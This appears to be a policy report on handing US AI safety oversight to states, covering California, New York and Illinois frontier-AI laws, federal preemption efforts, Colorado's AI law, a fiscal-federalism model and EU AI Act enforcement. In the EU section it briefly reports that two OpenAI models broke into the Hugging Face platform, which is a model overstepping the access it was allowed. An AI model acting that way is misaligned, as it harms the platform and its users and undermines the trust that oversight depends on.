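# Handing AI safety oversight to state governments with unequal technical capacity

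## What is being handed to the states, and how they came to hold it

AI safety oversight is the work a government does to learn of dangerous AI failures, advise people on avoiding them and penalise companies that break the rules. In the United States, the states are now responsible for much of that work. Congress has passed no general AI safety law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the largest AI models, and a growing number of other states regulate narrower uses, such as chatbots that talk to children.

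Devolution is the transfer of a public function from a national government to state or provincial ones, either by law or because the national government leaves the work undone. AI safety oversight is hard to devolve well because states differ so much in technical capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, computing access and outside expertise they can apply to an AI problem. A small state may be unable to carry out a duty that California can handle without much strain.

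### Incident response, guidance and enforcement

Incident response means receiving reports of AI failures, assessing them and acting on them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a developer must report any "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review each developer's report and may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The statute does not let the office order a company to change or withdraw a model, so it mostly acts on a report by alerting someone who can.

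Guidance means telling people how to build or use AI safely. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act of 2026, for example, requires chatbot operators to send the state attorney general a yearly report that includes any extra measurements the attorney general chooses, without explaining further. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act did not require the office to write rules, but the office drafted some so that companies would know what to send. This is a borderline case of guidance because rules are binding, while most guidance is voluntary advice.

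Enforcement means investigating companies and penalising the ones that break the law. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. An ongoing example is California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026.

The functions require different people. Someone who can judge at short notice whether a strange model behaviour is an emergency may be no use in a courtroom, so a state can be good at one function and nearly helpless at another.

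### How a function reaches a state

The orderly way to hand oversight to the states is to delegate it under a federal statute. Congress sets a national standard, and a federal agency approves a state's programme for applying it and continues to review that programme. States inspect workplaces for safety, supervise drinking water and license many radioactive materials on these terms. The state works to a standard that someone else wrote and often receives some federal money, and the agency can take the job back. No federal statute delegates any part of AI safety oversight.

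Federal withdrawal is less orderly, because the national government stops doing something and states either pick it up or leave it. The one real instance in this field involves President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to a chronology of federal AI actions by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The 10^26 figure later appeared in all three state laws. The example has limited significance, though, because the reporting duty had existed for little more than a year, and the order's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government rather than to private companies (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial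 Intelligence*).

States legislated on frontier AI, meaning the models that use the most computation, when no federal law existed, so most US oversight of it arose by neither of these routes. The federal government had only a testing programme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examines models before release for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

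That programme is still federal and voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. It also directs them to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order mentions states only as recipients of help with cyber defence. It directs the federal cybersecurity agency to ease their access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

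The federal government gave the states no inspectors, case files, test suites or budget, because it had hardly any and kept what it had. An office in Sacramento is now legally required to receive reports about misbehaving models, but much of the federal government's skill at examining such models remains at CAISI, and neither SB 53 nor the June order requires CAISI to help.

A state that makes its own law also has no federal agency to return the job to if it can't manage it. Congress can displace the law at any time, and California's SB 53 allows for this. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state's emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter.

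### The California, New York and Illinois laws

All three statutes define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and a large frontier developer also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

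The state laws are alike partly because New York scaled its own back. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before anyone had to comply with it, bringing it closer to California's law. The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois then modelled its law, SB 315, on the other two. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI and the first to require independent audits.

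| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York; accredited universities doing academic research are exempt | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
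| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, by an independent third party, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The three states faced nearly the same task. California and Illinois gave it to emergency management agencies, and New York gave it to its Department of Financial Services. None of these agencies routinely tests AI models. California and Illinois seem to have treated the problem as a disaster that must be reported quickly. New York's approach looks more like long-term supervision of large companies, which the department already does with banks and insurers, and its new office has broad power to write further rules. It is too early to tell whether any of the three agencies is well suited to the work, since two of the laws have not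 taken effect.

In every case the attorney general sues for the main penalties, not the agency that receives the reports. A state therefore needs competence in both offices and a way for them to communicate. Illinois has gone furthest in connecting the two. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report incidents to both offices, and both must review the reports.

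The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the statute's section on frameworks and disclosures, including whether it has followed its own safety framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. The audit still matters for a state short of engineers, because someone the state does not employ does much of the technical reading.

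These states also do not pass this authority on to local governments. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois law lets only the state regulate frontier models.

California may have added more since then. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state has enacted SB 813, which would have it certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims, and that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies on September 18, 2026 to recommend new safety plans. The article misdescribes Colorado's current law, so both California claims need a better source.

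### The dispute over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In 2025, the House of Representatives tried to preempt state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them into that year's budget bill. Forty attorneys general objected, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that also opposed the measure. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

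The president then took up the cause by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which President Trump signed on December 11, contains several separate instruments:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose access to certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
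- Agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their other discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for grounds on which existing federal powers might override state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption statute for Congress.

The draft statute was to exempt child safety laws, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchasing and use of AI. The order applies these exemptions only to the legislative proposal, not to the task force.

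The order makes three complaints: that fifty sets of rules are too much for companies to follow, especially start-ups; that some states push developers to build ideological bias into models; and that state laws reach beyond state borders. The start-up complaint has some force against a law like Colorado's, which applied to many ordinary businesses, but much less against the frontier laws, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The complaint about borders is harder for the states to answer, because companies do not train a separate model for each state. Any one state's rule on how developers manage a model's risks therefore affects, in practice, the model used in every state.

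Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued within days of the order that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. EPIC has taken a side in this dispute, but the order's design mostly supports his argument. The order relies on lawsuits, conditions on money and requests to other bodies, none of which cancels a state law directly. The later steps did not cancel any state law either. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covered a bipartisan House draft of June 4, the Great American AI Act. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) noted on November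 29 that the main attempts to override state laws in the past year had included no statute.

State legislators do not seem to have been deterred. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, said in June that they had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the Associated Press report on ABC News that included her remark, added that the White House had given no sign that it would go to court against a state's AI law. That is hard to reconcile with what the Justice Department had done in Colorado two months earlier.

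### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. Priebe and Riley (2026) trace its structure to the European Union's AI Act. The Colorado law addressed algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophe. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare to assess the system's impact, maintain a risk management policy and make disclosures to the attorney general.

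None of this took effect. Legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes what happened next. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department filed its own complaint on April 24, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. Three days later, a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold at the request of both xAI and Colorado's attorney general. The judge did not rule on any of the constitutional claims, although McDermott's headline says the court blocked the law. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

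The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system plays a part in an important decision about them, explain an adverse result within 30 days and offer human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law and, for the first three years, must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

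Colorado had already begun to retreat from its law, though the timing of the rewrite fits with federal pressure and the lawsuits probably hastened the retreat. The legislature had already postponed the law once, and the rewrite drew on a working group that Polis had convened in autumn 2025, probably before the December order. Polis had even supported the federal moratorium, while Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed it.

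The replacement law gave the AG's office only from mid-May to the end of December to write rules, and the office also took on the chatbot rules. It gathered informal comments until July 13, filed a draft on August 11 and set a formal hearing for October 26. The timing of the court case also depends on this rulemaking. Under the April order, xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of rules to ask for an injunction, and the AG agreed not to enforce the 2024 law until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) concludes that the stay makes it quite uncertain when the law will take effect, although the statute sets the date as January 1, 2027.

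### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard could result.

The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their generally applicable law, their protections for minors and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI. These exceptions would probably preserve much of Colorado's current law.

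On November 19 Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, a national minimum that states could exceed but not go below. Stricter state laws would stand, while the federal rule would replace weaker ones and apply in states that have none. This could be better for a state with little technical capacity, since its residents would get baseline protections that the state did not have to develop. Much would depend on who decides whether a state law is stricter. Illinois requires an audit that California does not, but its law does not require developers to publish a framework until 2028, so either state's law could be judged stricter depending on which requirements are counted.

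Any such bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new members' terms begin.

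## Choosing which functions to hand down

Whichever bill the new Congress takes up can treat incident response, guidance and enforcement differently. Fiscal federalism, the economics of how to divide public work among levels of government, has a standard test for deciding what to hand down. A policy designer can apply it to each function separately.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The central result is the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates stated in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. It holds that letting each local government provide the level of a service that suits its residents is at least as efficient as having the national government provide any single level everywhere. This is because places differ in how much of the service they need, so a single level is too much for some and too little for others.

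The theorem depends on four conditions:

- The benefits of the service stay inside the area that provides it.
- The service costs a local government the same as it would cost the national one.
- Each local government chooses the level that is best for its residents.
- The national government provides the same level everywhere.

AI oversight fits all four conditions poorly. The equal-cost condition is unlikely to hold when one state employs machine learning engineers and its neighbour has none. The benefits condition fails whenever one state's work protects people in another, which economists call a spillover.

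Thirty years later, in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) turned the theorem into a rule of thumb that covers regulation as well as spending. Under this rule, each service should go to the lowest level of government whose territory contains its benefits and costs. He offered it only as a guideline, since one country may reasonably treat a service as local while another treats it as national.

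### A worked example

Suppose a unit of oversight effort is worth 2 to the residents of a low-need state and 6 to the residents of a high-need state, perhaps because more employers and clinics there use AI. Supplying e units costs a state e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A state acting alone stops when the next unit would cost more than it is worth to its own residents. The low-need state therefore supplies 2 units and the high-need state 6.

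Now suppose a share s of each unit's benefit also reaches the other state, whose residents value it at their own rate. A unit of effort made in the low-need state is then worth 2 + 6s to the two states combined, and one made in the high-need state is worth 6 + 2s. With this cost formula, the ideal amounts of effort equal these values.

Missing the ideal level by d causes a loss of d²/2. States that ignore each other fall short by 6s and 2s, so the total loss under state control is (6s)²/2 + (2s)²/2, or 20s². The best uniform national level is the average of the two ideals, 4 + 4s. It misses each of them by 2(1 − s), for a total loss of 4(1 − s)². State control therefore produces the smaller loss when s is below about 0.31, and the uniform national level does when s is above it.

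Spillovers can also be harmful, as when one state's rule burdens people elsewhere. The White House makes this complaint about state AI laws. Under state control, a small harmful spillover causes the same loss as a helpful one of equal size, but the state does too much instead of too little. The model leaves out competition between states for business, which could reduce their effort further.

The model has so far assumed that both states are equally good at the work. Under that assumption, state control is clearly better when s is 0.1. The next case keeps s at 0.1 but makes one state pay three times the ordinary cost for the same effort, while the national government can still work in either state at the ordinary cost.

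| Who pays triple | Loss under state control | Loss under the uniform national level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0.2 | 3.24 |
| The low-need state | 2.3 | 3.24 |
| The high-need state | 13.0 | 3.24 |

A weak state pays more for each unit of effort, so it buys fewer units. Effort drops from 2 units to two-thirds of a unit in the low-need state, where residents have little at stake, and from 6 units to 2 in the high-need state, where each unit is worth three times as much.

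The asymmetry is larger than it appears in the table. If only the high-need state is weak, the national level becomes the better choice once that state's costs are about 19% above normal, but if only the low-need state is weak, its costs would have to reach twenty times normal. These figures are specific to this example, but the finding that capacity matters most where there is most to oversee should hold fairly widely. Average capacity across the fifty states is therefore a poor guide. A planner should first check whether the states where AI could do the most damage are able to oversee it.

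The example also helps in judging a federal floor. With s still at 0.1 and equal costs, a floor of 2.6 units, the ideal for the low-need state, would not affect the high-need state, which already does more than that. The loss falls to 0.02, far less than under either pure arrangement. *Tobin Meets Oates*, a paper on the best structure for a federation, reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which people care whether others receive a decent minimum. It finds that, of the systems it analyses, a national minimum with local top-ups is the most efficient across a relevant range of such preferences.

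A floor does not fix weak capacity, though. If the high-need state pays triple, adding the same floor raises the loss slightly, from 13.0 to about 13.2, because the state must then do more of the work it is bad at.

### What national control costs

All of the national loss in this example comes from requiring the same level in both states. If Congress could order 2.6 units in one state and 6.2 in the other, it would lose nothing, and state control could never do better.

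In *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, Breton objects that Oates made central provision uniform by definition, because Oates treated a central government that varied its services from place to place as already federal. Real central governments do vary their services. Breton's examples include Canada's federal government, which pursues different fishing policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts.

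Oates gave two practical reasons to expect uniformity anyway. A central agency rarely knows what each place needs, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give some places more than others. The information problem seems more serious for AI. A federal agency could probably post extra inspectors to one state without much protest, but it would struggle to find out which of that state's clinics were using which tools.

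Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, dropped the uniformity assumption and found that central provision has political drawbacks of its own. In their model, a legislature of locally elected representatives decides what each district gets, and taxpayers in all districts share the cost. Simpson (2020) works through two kinds of legislature in lecture slides on the model, which have the same title as the paper.

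In an uncooperative legislature, each of two districts has an even chance of controlling the decision. With no spillovers, the district in control gives itself twice the ideal amount of public spending, since the other district pays half the cost, and gives the other district nothing. In a cooperative legislature, representatives maximise their joint benefit. Voters expect this and elect people who want more public spending than they do, so total spending can be too high.

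Spillovers reduce the conflict, because a district that benefits from its neighbour's services has a reason to fund them. Central provision is therefore better only when spillovers are large enough, even if the districts are identical. Under Oates's assumptions, identical districts would do better with central provision if there were any spillover.

Besley and Coate modelled spending on things like roads and parks, so their result applies only loosely to a rule about AI models, but the risk of letting one body decide for everyone still applies. For example, the change of president in January 2025 ended the federal duty to report large training runs in all fifty states at once.

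The worked example gives a rough estimate of that risk. When spillovers are complete (s = 1), the case for national control is strongest, and the best uniform level achieves the full net benefit of 64. States acting alone achieve 44, and a national government that takes over the function and then does nothing achieves zero. The case for moving a function to Washington therefore depends on whether the national government will do the work. A law that displaced the states without replacing their efforts would be worse than leaving the function with them.

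Later work mostly keeps the basic result. In their review *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) agree that weak spillovers favour local provision and strong ones favour central provision. They add that a national government can correct for spillovers while leaving the states in charge, by paying part of the cost of each unit the states provide. They also describe models in which regions solve the problem themselves, for instance by voluntarily paying one another, but regard these as perhaps idiosyncratic exceptions. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that under some conditions greater spillovers reduce the advantage of central provision. The model is therefore useful for showing whether each consideration favours state or central provision, but its figure of 0.31 should not be treated as a measurable threshold.

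### Frontier models and local uses

For frontier models, nearly every consideration favours national oversight. A state that gets a dangerous flaw fixed protects the model's users in every other state, so s is close to 1. Uniform oversight has few drawbacks when every state would be supervising the same model, and local knowledge is little help in judging whether a model can design a pathogen. Testing also has large economies of scale, since it takes scarce specialists, computing power and access to the model, and fifty state laboratories would mostly repeat one another's work.

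The harm from local uses of AI in hiring, schools and clinics falls mainly on people in the state. The evidence is there too, in personnel files and patient records, and states run or license many of the institutions involved.

The same software is often sold in many states, even when each use of it is local. If a vendor sells one hiring tool in thirty states, a state that finds a flaw in it helps the other twenty-nine. So it makes sense to oversee the product separately from the way people use it. Testing the product resembles frontier oversight in many ways, while finding out whether nurses at a particular clinic feel able to overrule their software is local work.

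A state may also use AI itself. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty cases of government AI and found that state systems often combined helping people with controlling their access to services, particularly in welfare and public health. Thirty selected cases cannot show how common this is. Still, a state that oversees its own benefits software is checking itself, which weakens the assumption that it will choose what is best for residents. Some outside review of such software seems worth keeping, even though its use is local.

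**Incident response** should be split by the kind of incident. A national office should receive and assess reports about frontier models, so that developers file only once, the few people able to interpret the reports can work together, and warnings can reach every state at the same time. States can probably respond faster to physical consequences. If a model disrupts a water utility, for example, the state's emergency managers already know whom to call. The state should usually take the lead when a clinic's tool is faulty, because investigators need to visit. It should still send its findings to a national pool, since clinics in other states may be using the same tool.

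**Guidance** has the strongest economies of scale, because a good document costs almost nothing to copy. But each state then has a reason to wait for another to write it, so states acting alone will probably produce too little. It makes sense for a national body such as CAISI to write the technical core and for states to adapt it to their own schools, clinics and procurement rules. Speed matters less here, except after an incident, when people may need interim advice within hours. Handing guidance to a state with little technical capacity is also fairly safe, since the state can copy another state's text and nobody is required to follow the advice.

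**Enforcement** is the hardest of the three functions to assign. A state that sues a frontier developer pays for the experts and lawyers, but if it wins, the company changes its behaviour everywhere. That favours a national enforcer, or at least shared costs. Letting states sue as a backstop duplicates some work, but it guards against a single enforcer deciding for political reasons not to act. It also helps in urgent cases, since a state can ask a court for an order while a federal agency is still deciding what to do. State enforcement is much easier to justify for local uses, because the victims, witnesses and employers are nearby and attorneys general already enforce consumer protection law against businesses of this kind.

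The United States divides frontier oversight almost backwards by this test, since three states impose binding duties while federal testing is voluntary. This is still better than having no binding duties anywhere, given what a passive national government achieves in the worked example.

### How the European Union divided the work

The European Union wrote a similar split into its AI Act, adopted in 2024. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid enforcement model. The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products and tools that people build with AI.

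Each member state must name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority selects and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can demand documents and impose fines.

This follows the spillover test fairly closely, with one large difference. The Act sets the same rules for all 27 countries, which can vary only how they organise enforcement and how much effort they put into it. The EU therefore gives up much of the tailoring that Oates saw as the benefit of decentralising. It keeps the advantage of local knowledge but accepts the risk that some countries will enforce the rules badly. Marcelin notes that researchers expect uneven enforcement.

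The central half gained its main powers on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million.

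Centralising enforcement in the EU did not guarantee capacity or speed. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the Act, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, was reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

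The national half is further behind. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 member states. On June 17, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had made partial progress, often with a bill still before parliament, and six had named neither.

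Austria was among the six. On July 30, its opposition Green party complained that the government had spent a year arguing over which body should be responsible (Grüne, 2026). The party has reason to put this harshly, but the institute's count also shows no Austrian authority.

Denmark is harder to classify. The institute lists it among the nine, citing a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from August 6, says the country had not yet named a national supervisor. Both could be right if the 2025 law does not cover the duties that began in August 2026, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot.

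The European Commission can open a formal infringement procedure when a country misses a deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The EU has also given countries more time on the most demanding rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only added time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay still gives late countries a chance to build an authority before those rules apply.

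The division of supervision is also shifting towards the centre. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office should supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on draft procedures for cases against AI systems, which suggests that some version of the proposal survived. The change makes sense under the spillover test because a company's chatbot reaches as many countries as its underlying model, and separate national investigations would repeat much of the same work.

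The Act offers weaker authorities some help with the work that stays national. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the AI Office and, on request, national market surveillance authorities. National representatives also meet in the European AI Board, which only advises and coordinates. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Board's agenda for September 17, 2026 included recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance.

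Article 70 of the Act requires each national authority to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Whether a country has named its authority is a poor guide to whether it has those resources. Cyprus and Malta had named theirs by June 2026, while France and Germany were still working on legislation, yet Malta is very unlikely to have more AI expertise than France.

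## Measuring whether a state can do the job

A legislature can name an AI oversight agency in one line of a statute, so an agency's existence is weak evidence of technical capacity. No accepted index measures how well each state could oversee AI. A planner can count a few things directly, then check them against national data collected for other purposes, mostly on cybersecurity and legislatures.

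### Six things to count

Specialist staff matter most, because the other resources are of little use without them. A state's capacity depends on how many of its staff have tested a model themselves and could tell what is missing from a developer's report. Job titles are misleading, since a state's "chief AI officer" may only help agencies buy chatbots. Capacity also depends on who would be left if the best specialist resigned. State chief information security officers, who protect their states' own computer systems, had an average tenure of less than two years in 2024. That figure appears in NASCIO and Deloitte's *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), the latest in a series of surveys of these officials by the association of state chief information officers and a consulting firm.

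How a state's pay compares with what AI companies offer indicates whether it can fill specialist posts and keep them filled. In the 2026 survey, 37% of security chiefs put a competitive salary among the top three factors in attracting and keeping staff, up from 18% two years earlier, but more chose the opportunity to serve the state (53%) and the benefits package (51%). A raw salary gap therefore exaggerates the difficulty of hiring people who want public work. Hiring model specialists is probably more difficult than these figures suggest, because AI companies compete for them much harder than anyone competes for network security analysts.

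A budget shows whether the work will continue next year, but the figure is hard to interpret. States often include technical spending in larger IT or agency budgets, and NASCIO (2024) reported that more than a third of state security chiefs had no dedicated cybersecurity budget. A state may therefore fund the work without giving it a separate budget line, and where there is a large one, the money may come from a grant that runs out in a year.

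Legal powers are easier to check because they are written down. The most useful is the civil investigative demand, an order that makes a company hand over documents before the state has sued it. On March 31, 2026, Washington State extended its attorney general's power to issue these demands to discrimination, wage theft and several other areas, according to *The State AG Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm DLA Piper. Discrimination is the area most likely to matter for AI, since it could cover hiring software.

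A state can have a legal power and still fail to enforce it in court. Texas sued several television manufacturers over alleged surveillance of viewers, but the court dismissed the case against one of them, TCL, because it had no jurisdiction over the company. An AI developer in another state could raise the same objection, though it would be less likely to succeed if the developer sold its product to the suing state's residents.

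Access to computing and model testing determines whether a state can check a company's account of what went wrong. The number of tests an office has finished, and how long they took, is a better measure of this access than its count of processors or cloud credits. With an ordinary subscription and enough time, an office can test how a public chatbot talks to a 13-year-old, but no amount of computing will let it examine an internal model that the developer won't share. Some states already keep similar figures for ordinary software. In a report on its agencies' information security, Virginia counted 99 requests in 2024 to assess outside cloud services and 74 completed assessments.

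Time to mobilise is the hardest of the six measures to fake, provided it is measured to the right endpoint. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had produced of adults and possibly of minors. On February 17, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta's office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. California sent its first letter quickly, but a measure that ended there would leave out the wait to learn whether the model had changed. A state with no real cases can run a drill by sending the office a realistic incident report on a Friday evening and recording when someone who understands it first reads it.

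### The units states have built

Bonta told Reuters that the California office was "beefing up" its expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". *SB 69*, a bill in the California Legislature, would require the attorney general to run a programme of this kind. It calls for a designated team in the state's Department of Justice, work with universities, and legal and technical staff with knowledge of machine learning, whom the office could recruit or train. The office could meet part of this by training its existing lawyers, so a state could comply with such a law and still have nobody able to test a model.

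The Department of Financial Services, which houses New York's new office, has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) expects AI developers to face the same detailed document requests and examinations. The department's experience should help it a lot in judging whether a company follows its own procedures, but less in judging whether those procedures are adequate for a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, which gave the state about a year to prepare. She has also proposed a separate digital office to enforce AI disclosure rules and issue guidance. If New York creates both offices, they may compete for the same few specialists.

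Utah set up its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. The office studies how companies use AI and can relax particular rules for a company while it tests a product under agreed conditions. This gives a small staff direct experience with products before they are widely used. But that experience is mostly with local uses such as health care, and because the office exists partly to help companies launch products, it may be slower to see them as dangerous.

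Attorneys general are also hiring from the federal government. Elizabeth Maxeiner, who runs the antitrust bureau in the Illinois attorney general's office, said in March 2026 that states saw federal merger enforcement declining and responded by investing more in antitrust work, including by recruiting former Justice Department and FTC staff. These recruits know how to investigate a large company, which is valuable but is a different skill from evaluating a model. DLA Piper does not say how many recruits there are.

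The main unknown about these units is how many staff they have. Neither Reuters nor National Law Review gives a headcount for California's programme or New York's office. For comparison, the EU's model-evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 staff. A planner should ask each state office how many posts it has funded and how many it has filled, because announcements tend not to distinguish between the two.

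### What the cybersecurity surveys show

Cybersecurity is the closest field to AI oversight that has national data. Every state has a security chief, and responding to a hacked server takes some of the same skills as responding to a misbehaving model, such as reading the logs, judging how serious the problem is and reaching the right people. But the security chiefs' offices mostly defend the state's own systems, so good cybersecurity results probably overstate a state's readiness to examine someone else's model.

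NASCIO and Deloitte began their latest survey in October 2025 and heard from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Only 22% of the security chiefs, about 11 of the 51 who answered, said their staff had the skills to handle current and foreseeable needs, down from 47% in 2024. Eight reported significant gaps, and the typical state presumably lies in between. The survey does not name the states in each group.

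Probably the chiefs now expect harder attacks, many of them using AI, and are judging their staff by a higher standard. State employees can hardly have lost half their skills in two years. Deloitte also sells cybersecurity services to states, so it has some interest in finding a shortage. Still, the answers about hiring suggest that applicants are easier to find than they were, and that states lack funded posts and particular skills. The share of chiefs who named a lack of available professionals among their top five barriers fell from 50% in 2022 to 22% in 2026. Eight states reported that their cybersecurity budgets had shrunk, whereas none had in 2024.

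The survey also shows that many states rely on outside help for part of their apparent capacity. In 2026, 65% of states outsourced at least part of their incident response, up from 27% in 2022. Over the last two years, the share that turned to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a national body that helps governments with cyber threats, fell from 57% to 24%. The center had lost its federal funding and started charging for membership. A state that looked competent in 2024 may have been relying on help it no longer gets, so a capacity assessment should record who employs the people doing the work and what happens if the contract or grant ends.

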